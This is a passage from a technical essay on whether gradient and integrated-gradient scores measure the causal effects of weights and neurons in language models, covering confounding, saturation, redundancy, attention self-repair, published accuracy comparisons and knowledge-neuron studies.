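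The gradient's dependence on b does not seem misleading. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to y when b is 5 and adds 100 when b is 100, so any measure of a's effect for a particular input ought to depend on b. Chattopadhyay and colleagues want the average effect over many values of the other inputs, which is reasonable, but the individual effect is no less causal than the average. Their own method for estimating the average relies on the network's second derivatives.

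*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects to published papers that treat a feature's score as a measure of its importance for "the underlying phenomenon" outside the model. The objection is sound for inputs. A bank's model may depend heavily on an applicant's postcode, even though moving house would not make the applicant more likely to repay a loan. The objection does not apply to weights, because they have no counterpart outside the model.

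### Do gradients inherit confounding from the data?

Zheng and colleagues argue the opposite in the most detail. They study models that answer questions about images. These models convert an image into visual tokens, often more than a thousand, and dropping the unimportant ones saves computation. Their example is a picture of a red car on a beach with the question "What color is the car?" They argue that existing scores rate the beach tokens highly because cars and beaches often appear together in the training data, although the beach is irrelevant to the answer.

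The quantity they want is the size of

E[Y | do(v = actual value)] − E[Y | do(v = 0)],

where v is a visual token and Y is the model's output. They estimate it by multiplying the token's vector by the gradient, just as one multiplies a weight by its gradient. They then state that this estimate "still suffers from confounding bias", because they computed the gradient on observational data, and they subtract a correction based on the covariance between visual and text tokens.

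Even if this were right, it would not apply to weights. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a confounder in this setting as an input that influences both other inputs and the output. Visual tokens vary together from one image to the next because they have a common cause, the image, but the weights are the same for every image.

The claim is doubtful for tokens as well. Zheng and colleagues describe a confounding path that runs from one token back to the image, then forward through another token to the output. The gradient blocks that path because it holds the other tokens fixed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels have common causes, yet someone can paint over one patch of an image without changing its neighbours. If the beach tokens have a large gradient, then changing them slightly would change this model's output, even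 if that dependence is unwanted and comes from an accidental pattern in the training data.

The paper's own mathematics supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues bound the gap between the uncorrected score and the true effect of removing a token, and the bound contains only the error of the linear approximation, with no term for confounding. Their justification for the correction also looks wrong. It relies on the backdoor criterion, under which one can remove confounding by adjusting for variables that block every path between cause and effect that starts with an arrow into the cause. They say that the text tokens block the path through the image because the text is independent of the image-level confounder. But the text tokens do not lie on that path, so they cannot block it.

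The correction may still help choose tokens. With 128 visual tokens kept in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method averaged 63.2 over ten benchmarks, compared with 62.5 without the correction and 62.0 with the gradient score alone. The 0.7-point gain from the correction does not show that it removed any confounding. Testing that would require masking the tokens one at a time and checking whether the corrected or the uncorrected score came closer to the measured effects.

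### Small changes, removals and answers

The correlation argument holds only for the conclusions that people draw from a derivative. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues criticize "causal interpretations that outrun the evidence" in research on language models. Researchers can make this mistake in several ways even when the gradient is perfectly accurate.

One mistake is to treat the effect of nudging a weight as the effect of removing it, do(w = 0). *Toward Transparent AI* is right that a gradient explanation is only as good as the local linear approximation behind it, and the quality of that approximation varies. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reports that the effects of shifting each input by one standard deviation correlated highly with gradient scores. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), the rank correlation between gradients and measured effects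 for components of small transformers was 0.72 on one task and 0.27 on another.

Sensitivity also differs from necessity and sufficiency, even when the linear approximation is exact, because a behaviour measure varies continuously while the behaviour people care about is often a choice between two answers. For example, a prompt might falsely state that London is the capital of Poland, giving m = logit("London") − logit("Warsaw") = 3. A weight that contributes 0.5 to m has a causal effect, but removing it only lowers m to 2.5. "London" remains more probable, so the weight was not necessary for that answer. Adding the same contribution to a run where m is −3 raises m to −2.5. "Warsaw" remains more probable, so the weight was not sufficient for "London" either.

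Many studies follow the gradient score with a test of necessity. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) looks for "indispensable" neurons, meaning that accuracy drops substantially when the researchers suppress them. They choose the neurons on one set of questions and suppress them on another, which helps rule out neurons that matter only for the first set. A drop in accuracy would not show that these neurons can do the reasoning without the rest of the model.

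### A theorem about integrated gradients

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients can be worse than the derivative for questions about small changes, even though they look like a remedy for the derivative's narrow scope.

Their theorem is about input features. A user wants to know how a model's output f changes when one feature moves a short distance from its present value while the others stay fixed. There are two candidate answers, for example that the output rises and that it falls, and the user has to choose between them from the feature's attribution score. The theorem covers every scoring method with these properties:

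- It is complete: the scores add up to f at the actual input minus the average of f over the baseline inputs.
- It is linear: if f is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would give it alone.

Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, another popular method, which averages a feature's contribution over different subsets of the other features.

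Let p₁ be the user's chance of choosing the first answer when it is true, and p₂ the chance of choosing the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously, and at least some of the baseline must lie outside the short range that the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour within that range with a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet the second condition when the behaviour within the range is itself piecewise linear.

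A model with a single feature shows how the proof works. Let the actual input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. Model A computes f = x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradients are 1 and −1, so they distinguish the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always distinguish a feature that matters locally from one that does not, provided the change is small enough.

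Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether such awkward models are rare. They studied a very simple family, f = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve, which is too simple to meet the theorem's conditions. For suitable baselines, the score has the opposite sign to the derivative more than a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and moved each feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

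The theorem is about local behaviour, and integrated gradients do better at measuring the effect of removing a feature. In the example, moving x from 1 to 0 lowers the output of both models by exactly 1, which equals the score integrated gradients give x in each. Completeness guarantees this match when there is a single feature, but the score may not equal the effect of removal when several features interact, as the weights w₂ and w₃ in the three-weight model showed.

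The theorem as it stands does not apply to the scores used to rank weights. It requires completeness, which the raw gradient and the product of weight and gradient both lack, as the three-weight model showed. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero weights are complete and linear if one fixes the prompt and treats the weights as the inputs, but the richness condition is an obstacle because a model's design restricts how its output can depend on each weight. In the three-weight model, the output is linear in each weight separately, so it cannot rise and then fall as one weight grows, and model B has no counterpart. A transformer allows more complicated curves, but not necessarily every curve the proof needs. The theorem is still a good reason not to read the sign of an integrated score as the direction in which a small edit would move the output.

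Neuron scores come closer to the theorem's setting, because a layer's activations are inputs to the later layers, which themselves form a neural network. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, which learns a ranking of components. Their main reason is that the method directly optimises a loss chosen by the researcher, the kind of approach Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

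### Confounding by the choice of prompts

In many gradient studies, the choice of prompts introduces confounding. Suppose a researcher wants to find the weights that make a model follow a false statement in the prompt. Each conflict prompt is a 300-word article about Poland, with one sentence that gives London as the capital, followed by a question asking for the capital. Each control prompt is only the question. The measure m is again logit("London") − logit("Warsaw"). The researcher averages abs(w × g) over each set of prompts and ranks the weights by the difference between the two averages.

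Suppose weight A helps carry information forward from long passages, whether the passages are true or false, and weight B matters only when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. The averages below are invented.

| Prompt | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Article naming London, then the question | 9 | 4 |
| Question alone | 1 | 1 |
| Same article naming Warsaw, then the question | 9 | 1 |
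| One sentence naming London, then the question | 1 | 4 |

The question alone is a poor control because the conflict prompts both contain a contradiction and are much longer. With this control, A scores 9 − 1 = 8 and B scores 4 − 1 = 3, so the researcher mistakenly reports A as a weight for handling conflicts. The matched control is the same article with "Warsaw" in place of "London", which keeps the length and removes the contradiction. Against this control, A scores 9 − 9 = 0 and B scores 4 − 1 = 3. As a further check, in the last row a single sentence creates the conflict, and there A hardly matters while B matters as much as before.

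The gradients were correct throughout: nudging A really does move m on the conflict prompts. The mistake was to call A a conflict weight.

Ablation could seem to confirm this mistake. Without A, the model might stop using the article and answer "Warsaw" from memory, as one would expect if A made the model follow false statements. To catch the mistake, the researcher would have to ablate A on true articles about subjects the model knows nothing about. If the model fails to use those articles too, A has no special role in conflicts between an article and the model's memory.

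Comparing the sizes of the scores in the matched control, rather than their signed values, avoids sending weight A back to the top of the ranking. A carries forward whichever city the article names, so it pushes m up in one version of the article and down in the other. Its signed scores might be +9 and −9, and subtracting them would give 18.

One matched control also does not rule out every alternative explanation. An article that calls London the capital of Poland contains an unexpected word, and some weights may respond to unexpected words of any kind. A second control could name Warsaw correctly but state elsewhere that the Vistula flows through Lisbon. Weights that score just as highly on that version are probably responding to unexpected words in general. Question wording needs the same attention, as Fouilhé and colleagues showed.

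The Northeastern course page on causal localisation recommends pairing "France" with "Germany" rather than with "The United States of America", which differs from it in length. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) reports that Slobodkin and colleagues identified context length as a mediator, a variable through which an effect passes, in analyses of where a network represents linguistic concepts. Studies of bias face the same problem when gendered grammar and stereotypes occur in the same prompts.

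### From the weights back to the training data

Even when a gradient at the final weights identifies weights that cause an answer, it doesn't show which training texts caused that answer. The intervention do(w = w₀ + ε) sets the weight directly and bypasses training, so its effect carries no information about which texts gave the weight its value.

Elazar and colleagues study the second kind of claim. They ask, for instance, whether a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" is simply choosing the place that appears most often alongside his name, while ignoring the word "born". The direct test would be to change how often the names occur together in the training data, retrain the model and compare its predictions. Since this is impractical for large models, they estimate the result from existing data with the backdoor formula

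P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values z of the confounder Z. The formula compares cases that have the same value of Z and then averages over those values. In the Obama example, Y is whether the model predicts the place that occurs most often with the name, X is whether a given place has that status, and Z is how often that place and the name occur together.

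The researchers tested three such shortcuts in 32 language models and found significant effects. These results depend on a causal graph that they drew themselves and revised until they agreed on it, and a missing arrow could change the estimates. The usual warning that correlation does not imply causation applies fully here, because researchers observe word counts and predictions together.

Gradients can help answer this question if researchers also compute them for the training examples. Influence functions combine the gradient of a test prediction with the gradient of the loss on one training example to approximate how the prediction would change if the model had been trained without that example. Elazar and colleagues cite Akyürek and colleagues, who found that existing influence methods could not reliably trace a model's factual statements back to the training data.

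## Why a gradient score can misjudge the effect of removing a weight

A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to a weight, but removing the weight is usually a large change. The error depends on how the behaviour measure m bends between the weight's present value and zero. The Taylor expansion that Le Cun and colleagues applied to the loss works for any smooth m. When a researcher zeroes a group of weights, each weight i in the group changes by −wᵢ, so

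change in m = −Σ gᵢwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢwᵢ² + Σ hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + higher terms,

where gᵢ, hᵢᵢ and hᵢⱼ have the same meanings as in Optimal Brain Damage and the third sum counts each pair of removed weights once.

The first-order estimate is the first sum alone. If the researcher removes only one weight, there are no pairs, and the error comes from hᵢᵢ and the higher terms. Removing a group also brings in the pairs, and their number grows roughly with the square of the group's size. The 1,500 weights that Datta and colleagues zeroed at once form about 1.1 million pairs. Scores can therefore be accurate for each weight removed alone but badly wrong for the group, as they were for w₂ and w₃ in the three-weight model.

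### Saturation

The error for a single weight is worst where m has levelled off. Take

y = sigmoid(w₁ + w₂),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, as a probability requires. With both weights at 6, y is 0.999994. The curve is almost flat there, with a gradient of about 0.000006 for each weight.

| Removed | First-order estimate of the fall in y | With second-order terms added | Integrated gradients | Measured fall |
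|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ only | 0.000037 | 0.00015 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| w₁ and w₂ | 0.000074 | 0.00052 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first-order estimate is too small by a factor of 67 for removing one weight and by a factor of almost 6,800 for removing both. Adding second derivatives barely helps, because the removal is such a large change that the terms of the expansion grow before they shrink. For one weight, the successive terms, starting with the first-order estimate, are very nearly in the proportion 6, 18, 36, 54, 65, 65, 56 and so on, and they add up to about 402.

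Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero weights give each weight a score of 0.25. The two scores correctly add up to 0.5, the effect of removing both weights, but each is a hundred times the effect of removing one weight alone. Half of each score comes from the first 9% of the path, where both weights are a small fraction of their original values.

Measuring the log-odds of y, log(y/(1 − y)), instead of y itself solves the problem in this example. The log-odds equal w₁ + w₂ = 12, so each weight has a gradient of 1 and an estimated effect of 6, which matches the actual drop of 6 when either is removed. This is another reason to prefer a difference of logits to a probability. But using logits removes the flattening only at the end of the model, and attention heads and neurons have flat regions of their own.

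A ReLU neuron is an extreme case. Suppose its weighted inputs add up to 2 − 5 = −3, where a weight w contributes the −5. The neuron is off, and its derivatives of every order with respect to w are zero. Removing w leaves an input of 2 and turns the neuron on. Integrated gradients from zero weights also give w a score of zero, because shrinking all the incoming weights together keeps the sum negative along the path. Most current models use smoother activation functions, which have a small gradient where ReLU has none.

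Gradient estimates of activation patching have the same weakness. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the first-order score as unreliable wherever the gradient is near zero on the original prompt, because the score is then small however much the activation matters. It too uses integrated gradients as a remedy, but along a path between two prompts, so it doesn't need to compute gradients on models with shrunken weights.

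### Redundancy under a threshold

Redundancy can also go with large gradients. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the margin

m = w₁ + w₂ − 2

is above zero, and both weights are 3. The margin is 4, and each weight has a gradient of 1 and a score of 3. Removing either weight lowers the margin to 1, so the answer stays right. Removing both lowers it to −2, and the answer is wrong.

Here, all the second derivatives of m are zero, so the first-order estimates of m are exact for each weight and for the pair. The sudden change happens when the model picks the answer with the higher logit. The gradient of correctness ("right or wrong") is zero on both sides of that step and undefined at the step itself, so no Taylor expansion of correctness around the present weights can predict when the answer will flip.

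If we count right answers, removing either weight alone loses none of them, but removing both loses all of them. Each weight seems to make up for the loss of the other, although neither contributes any more when the other is gone. In this example, both weights rank at the top by gradient and at the bottom by single ablation. In the saturated sigmoid, both rank near the bottom by gradient. Whether the gradient scores of redundant weights are too high or too low therefore depends on whether the levelling-off comes before or after the behaviour measure.

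Testing every pair would reveal such cases, but only for large components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which take less than two minutes per prompt at a hundred forward passes a second. Its 36,864 neurons form 679 million pairs, which would take eleven weeks, and three or more neurons can be redundant together even when no pair is. (Learned masks, which search for a whole set of parts at once, are one way around this.)

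### Heroes and bloats in small transformers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, a preprint by Donald Ye (May 2026 version), reports redundancy of this kind in trained models. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers from 1 to 99. Each model has four layers, each with four attention heads and one feed-forward layer, for a total of 20 components. The training lists had 3 to 7 numbers and the test lists had 8 to 11, so the models had to generalise to longer lists. Ye used ten random seeds (starting points for training) and dropped one for reversal because its model was not accurate enough to use.

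Ye ranked the components by gradient and by causal effect. The gradient ranking used the size of the loss gradient, averaged over 50 batches and adjusted for the number of weights. For heads, it covered only the value and output matrices. The causal ranking used the drop in accuracy when Ye replaced a component's output with its average or with zero. A Hidden Hero is a component that ranks at least six places lower by gradient than by causal effect, and a Gradient Bloat is one that ranks at least six places higher.

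| Result | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, average-value ablation | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Rank correlation, zero ablation | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Fall in accuracy after removing the top two Heroes | 36.4 points | 13.9 points |
| Fall in accuracy after removing the top two Bloats | 10.1 points | 25.4 points |

Under average-value ablation, the rank correlations for the sorting models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. The mismatch also varied by layer. Across all ten sorting models, the second layer had 21 of the 35 Bloat heads, while the last layer had 17 of the 31 Hero heads and no Bloats. The second layer also had the largest average gradient, 0.172, compared with 0.052 in the last layer.

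Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points when Ye removed Bloats from the sorting models one at a time, and by 43.8 points when Ye removed them together. Ye concludes that the Bloats form a redundant circuit whose members compensate for one another, and that every member gets a high gradient score because gradients cannot reflect this compensation.

The paper describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the single removals predict, but it gets 14 by dividing the joint drop of 43.8 points by the average single drop. If components acted independently, their joint drop would equal the sum of their single drops, so removing ten of them would give a ratio of ten with no redundancy. The paper does not state how many Bloats it removed together. If it removed all the Bloat heads, about 3.5 per model by its own count, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint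 drop would be about four times that sum. If it removed two per model, the joint drop would be about seven times the sum. Either ratio still suggests redundancy, but much less than "14 times" does.

The average also hides large differences between models. In one model, single removals lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and the joint removal lowered it by 14, less than we would expect from two independent removals. In two others, the joint removal lowered accuracy to zero. The drops from single removals are also low partly by definition, because a component counts as a Bloat only if it ranks low when removed alone. The paper gives no joint and single figures for other groups of heads, so we cannot tell whether removing any three or four heads from such a small model would do similar damage.

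Ye reports only accuracy, which here means getting the entire list right. This is a threshold like the one in the margin example. If removing each bloat lowered the margin a little, the same pattern would appear even if the bloats did not compensate for one another. Measuring the loss or the logit margin after single and joint removals would help separate the two explanations. If the joint fall in the margin equalled the sum of the single falls, the threshold alone would be enough to explain the results.

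The low correlation on sorting (0.27) is also weaker evidence against gradients in general than it seems, because Ye ranked components by the raw size of the gradient, without multiplying it by the weights. The result is evidence against ranking by raw gradients, but it does not show how well −w × g would have done in the same models.

Ye writes in the abstract that Bloats have "negligible functional impact", but in the table, removing two Bloats did more damage to sorting than removing two Heroes. The 36.4-point figure for Heroes comes from reversal, the task on which the gradient ranking did fairly well. These are single-author results on two toy tasks. Ye argues that gradients should do worse on language models because toy tasks are the easiest setting for them, but leaves replication in models such as GPT-2 to future work.

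### Self-repair inside attention

Interpretability researchers call it "self-repair" when removing one part has a surprisingly small effect because other parts make up for it. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form that occurs inside a single attention head and makes gradients too small. A head's queries and keys give each earlier position an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into shares. The head's output o is the average of the positions' values, weighted by these shares.

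In their example, three positions have shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so o is 1. Removing the first attention score moves its share to the second position, which has the same value, so o remains 1. Removing only the second score also leaves o at 1. Removing both moves the whole share to the third position, so o falls to 0.

When each value is a single number, the gradient of the output with respect to attention score aⱼ works out as

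∂o/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × (Vⱼ − o),

where sⱼ is the position's share and Vⱼ its value. For the first position this is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Edin and colleagues prove the general version: if all the positions with substantial shares push the final logit equally, the gradients of their attention scores are close to zero. The pair term is close to zero too, so second derivatives would not reveal the problem.

The first-order estimate correctly predicts that removing either attention score alone changes nothing. But neither the gradient nor one-at-a-time ablation shows that the output depends on the two scores together. The query and key matrices influence the output only through the attention scores, so their weights will get low gradient scores in such a head, while the weights of the value and output matrices can still get high ones.

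Whether a low score is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Edin and colleagues compare the two positions to two soldiers in a firing squad who each fire a fatal shot, an example from the causal theorist Judea Pearl. Both soldiers are responsible, even though the prisoner would have died if only one had fired. They therefore want to credit both positions, but not backup parts that become active only after a removal. This is a reasonable standard for describing how the model produced its answer. Someone who plans to delete one weight needs to know the effect of that deletion, and a score of zero is correct for that purpose.

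Their method, GIM, leaves the forward pass alone and changes backpropagation in three places:

- In each softmax, it computes the gradient as if the attention scores had first been divided by 2. This evens out the shares, so more positions have a substantial share and the gradients are less likely to cancel. With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values as above, the gradient for each of the first two scores rises from about 0.0045 to about 0.015.
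- It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. This step rescales the residual stream by its overall size, so removing one signal makes the divisor smaller and the remaining signals larger, which masks part of the loss.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as queries and keys. Applied to w₂ and w₃ in the three-weight model, the same rule would give each a score of 1.5, as integrated gradients do.

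Edin and colleagues first checked how common the problem is by taking attention patterns in which several positions contributed to the answer and removing the two largest attention scores, separately and together. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, removing both scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They measured these effects inside the head, with the later layers' gradients held fixed, so the result shows self-repair within the head but not how much the final answer depends on it.

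They then tested GIM on seven models and six datasets by removing prompt tokens. Removing the tokens with the highest scores should change the output a lot, and removing those with the lowest scores should change it little. On a fact-checking dataset with LLaMA-3.2 1B, removing the top tokens had an average effect of 0.62 with GIM, compared with 0.39 for the product of input and gradient and 0.28 for integrated gradients. AttnLRP, an earlier set of changes to backpropagation from which GIM borrows the halving rule, reached 0.60. GIM had the best scores for most combinations of model and dataset, but on the same dataset with Gemma-2 2B, integrated gradients scored 0.47 and GIM scored 0.42. When the researchers scored the model's internal representations instead of prompt tokens, GIM did best in the early layers, and integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones.

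Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that countering self-repair is what improved the results, since the change to softmax also alters the gradients in other ways. The same change sometimes made scores worse on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and they could not establish why. They also did not score individual weights. GIM's scores are no longer derivatives of m, so the argument that a derivative is the effect of a small intervention does not cover them. Whether they can be called causal depends on how well they match the results of actual removals.

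### How accurate first-order estimates are

Despite these failures, interpretability practitioners report informally that gradient scores, especially integrated ones, often nearly match the results of ablating each component in turn. Published comparisons partly support this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the first-order estimate with the measured effect of patching an entire internal state. The median gap was between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model.

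The remaining error in *Whose Effect Is It?* behaves like the curvature terms of a Taylor expansion. For test sets with a particular symmetry, theory predicts that taking the gradient halfway through the patch, instead of at the start, will roughly halve the error and reverse its sign. The sign reversed in 880 of 882 cases. The main exception to the good agreement was Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final logits through a function that levels off for large values. This is another case of saturation, and using a logit as the measure doesn't avoid it because the function flattens the logits themselves.

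The study of small transformers did not compare raw gradients with the first-order estimate, but Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so for larger models in *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression*. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Raw gradients shrank with depth, while the loss from removing a layer's experts followed a different pattern. Within a layer, the size of an expert's gradient was not meaningfully related to the loss from removing that expert. But the first-order estimate, which multiplies each expert's output by its gradient, correlated at 0.959 with the measured effects in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. Adding second-order terms raised the correlation to 1.000 but took about 17 times as much computation.

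This is evidence about weights as well as activations, since zeroing an expert's output has the same effect as zeroing all the weights in its last matrix. The result may favor the estimate more than a test on final answers would, because Ding and colleagues define the loss relative to the layer's original output. It also concerns one expert at a time, and good estimates for single removals evidently do not guarantee a good choice of thousands of parts to remove together. When Ding and colleagues pruned half of the model's channels (the hidden units inside the experts) and then fine-tuned it, the model scored 41.5% on grade-school mathematics problems if the channels were chosen by the product of weight and gradient, and 58.2% if they were chosen by activation size alone.

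*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the gradient estimate by shrinking the residual stream at one token and one layer by various fractions and measuring how much less probable the correct answer became. The median measured drop stayed within about 10% of the prediction. The test covered eight worked mathematics solutions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and only the quarter of token-and-layer combinations with the largest measured effects. This selection leaves out combinations where the gradient predicted a large drop but the measured drop was small, and a median can also hide large errors in individual cases.

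A separate check compared the 30% of tokens with the highest first-order scores for necessity with the 30% chosen by actual removal. The two sets overlapped by 72%, compared with 30% expected by chance. That is good enough for the paper's purpose, compressing a chain of reasoning, but more than a quarter of the selected tokens still differed. Both checks concern activations. No change to the weights is equivalent to shrinking the residual stream at a single token, because weights act at every token, so the 10% figure does not carry over to removing a weight.

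The estimated effects can also fail completely to match the measured ones. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one model, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured patching effects was only 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the two prompts differed in a direction, the estimated effect was positive and larger than for any other kind of change, but the measured effect was negative.

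Researchers can exploit patterns in these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied attribution patching, the usual name for the first-order estimate of an activation patch. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, many components had errors of the same sign. A given component also tended to have a similar error on every prompt of a task, so using more prompts does not average the error away. One would expect errors to share a sign if many components feed into the same flat region, as both weights do in the sigmoid example, but the paper does not trace the errors to that cause.

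Zhang and colleagues use the pattern to correct the estimates. On a new prompt, they measure the true effects of a small sample of components from all parts of the ranking, then shift the estimate for every unmeasured component by the sample's median error. They use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with measuring only the components with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual-completion prompts, corrections learned from separate prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error. Using those same measurements directly as the averages was 6 to 15 times worse.

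In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the first-order estimate on weights as a screening tool. They copy the weights of one head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, and measure how far this restores an internal state associated with following instructions. They test every head this way, but there are too many neurons to test each one. Instead, they estimate a neuron's effect by multiplying the change tuning made to each of its weights by that weight's gradient, then adding up the results. Tuning usually changes weights by much less than their full size, and the second-order error grows with the square of the change, so the estimate should be more reliable here than for deletion.

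Sun and colleagues use the exact test only to check the top-ranked candidates. This reveals estimates that are too high, but it misses parts that rank low because of saturation or self-repair, since those are never tested. Finding them requires exact measurements of lower-ranked parts, such as those in the sample that Zhang and colleagues draw from every level of the ranking.

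## Do high-scoring neurons and weights store the fact?

Removing a neuron can show that a model's answer depends on it. Researchers who study factual recall often also claim that the neuron stores the fact. This claim goes back to a study of BERT, and much of the evidence against it comes from repeating that study's tests with other prompts and better controls.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They used 27,738 facts with about nine wordings each. They scored each of BERT's 36,864 neurons by integrated gradients of the correct answer's probability, raising the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps.

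The formula in the paper changes one neuron at a time, so the score should match the measured effect of zeroing that neuron. But scoring every neuron this way on nine wordings would take about 6.6 million gradients, and the search took an average of 13.3 seconds per fact. The software therefore presumably changes many neurons at once, and the score would then only approximate the effect of zeroing one.

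For each wording, Dai and colleagues first keep the neurons whose score is at least 20% of the highest. They then keep only those that recur in at least 70% of the wordings, because a neuron that handles syntax or one particular word should drop out when the wording changes. They adjust the 70% threshold up or down until each relation has an average of two to five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13, but this is little evidence of how concentrated facts are, because they adjust the threshold to reach that range however many neurons a fact depends on.

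| Change to the neurons | Effect with knowledge neurons | Effect with comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | Probability of the correct answer falls by 29.0% | Falls by 1.5% (neurons chosen by activation) |
| Activations doubled | Rises by 31.2% | Falls by 1.3% (neurons chosen by activation) |
| Outgoing weights rewritten for a new answer | New answer comes first for 34.4% of facts | 0% (random neurons) |

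These are relative changes, so a fall of 29% would lower a probability from 0.60 to about 0.43, which often leaves the correct answer in first place. To rewrite a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's vector from each neuron's outgoing weights and added eight times the new answer's vector. Random neurons are a weak comparison here because changing a neuron's outgoing weights has almost no effect if the neuron barely activates on the prompt. Neurons with similar activations would have been a fairer control.

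### Changing a fact, needing a neuron and storing a fact

Three separate claims about a neuron are easy to confuse: that it scores high, that changing it changes the answer, and that it stores the fact. People can easily infer the third from the first two. For example, a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, describes BERT as having neurons that store relational facts, and says that controlling them makes the correct answer more or less likely. Its author later called a sceptical reply "quite reasonable". An invented example can show how the three claims differ.

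Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 logits on the Colosseum prompt. Neuron A fires when the prompt mentions the Colosseum, and its outgoing weights add 6 to the lead, while the rest of the model subtracts 2. Neuron B also fires on this prompt, but its outgoing weights don't affect either city's logit. Neuron C fires on any prompt that asks for a city, and A cannot fire unless C does.

| Question | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
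|---|---|---|---|
| Can new outgoing weights change the answer to "Paris"? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model lose "Rome" if we zero the neuron? | Yes, the lead falls to −2 | No | Yes, because A falls silent |
| Do its weights link the Colosseum to Rome? | Yes | No | No |

B's outgoing weights have large gradients because B is active, but the sum of weight times gradient is zero for B and 6 for A. The sum therefore separates neurons that are needed for the answer from those that could only change it. Neither score can separate A from C on this prompt. Separating them requires other prompts, such as a question about the Eiffel Tower, where the model still depends on C but not on A.

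Dai and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. On average, two facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons, but two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of about four. Some of the neurons therefore probably resemble C. Before rewriting a fact, they excluded any neuron shared by at least 10% of the facts with the same relation.

Storage is the hardest of the three claims to test because nobody knows in advance where a trained model keeps a fact. Researchers can create a case where the location is known by training only a few chosen neurons on a new text. They can then check whether a gradient score finds those neurons. However, a text that researchers force into a few neurons may be easier to find than one that ordinary training has spread across the model.

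### The same method finds neurons for grammar

The method used to find knowledge neurons also finds neurons for grammar, which is evidence that knowledge neurons are not special to facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to BERT's choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". They found one neuron for singular and another for plural. The plural neuron appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron appeared for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of nouns paired with "that".

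Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words that weren't used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, although English allows "scattered rioting" as well as "scattered showers". The neuron seems to track which words usually occur with plural nouns, rather than the grammatical rule. The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons.

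Zeroing rarely changed which word BERT preferred. The largest drop in accuracy on the grammar pairs was from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite other researchers' tests, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the desired answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

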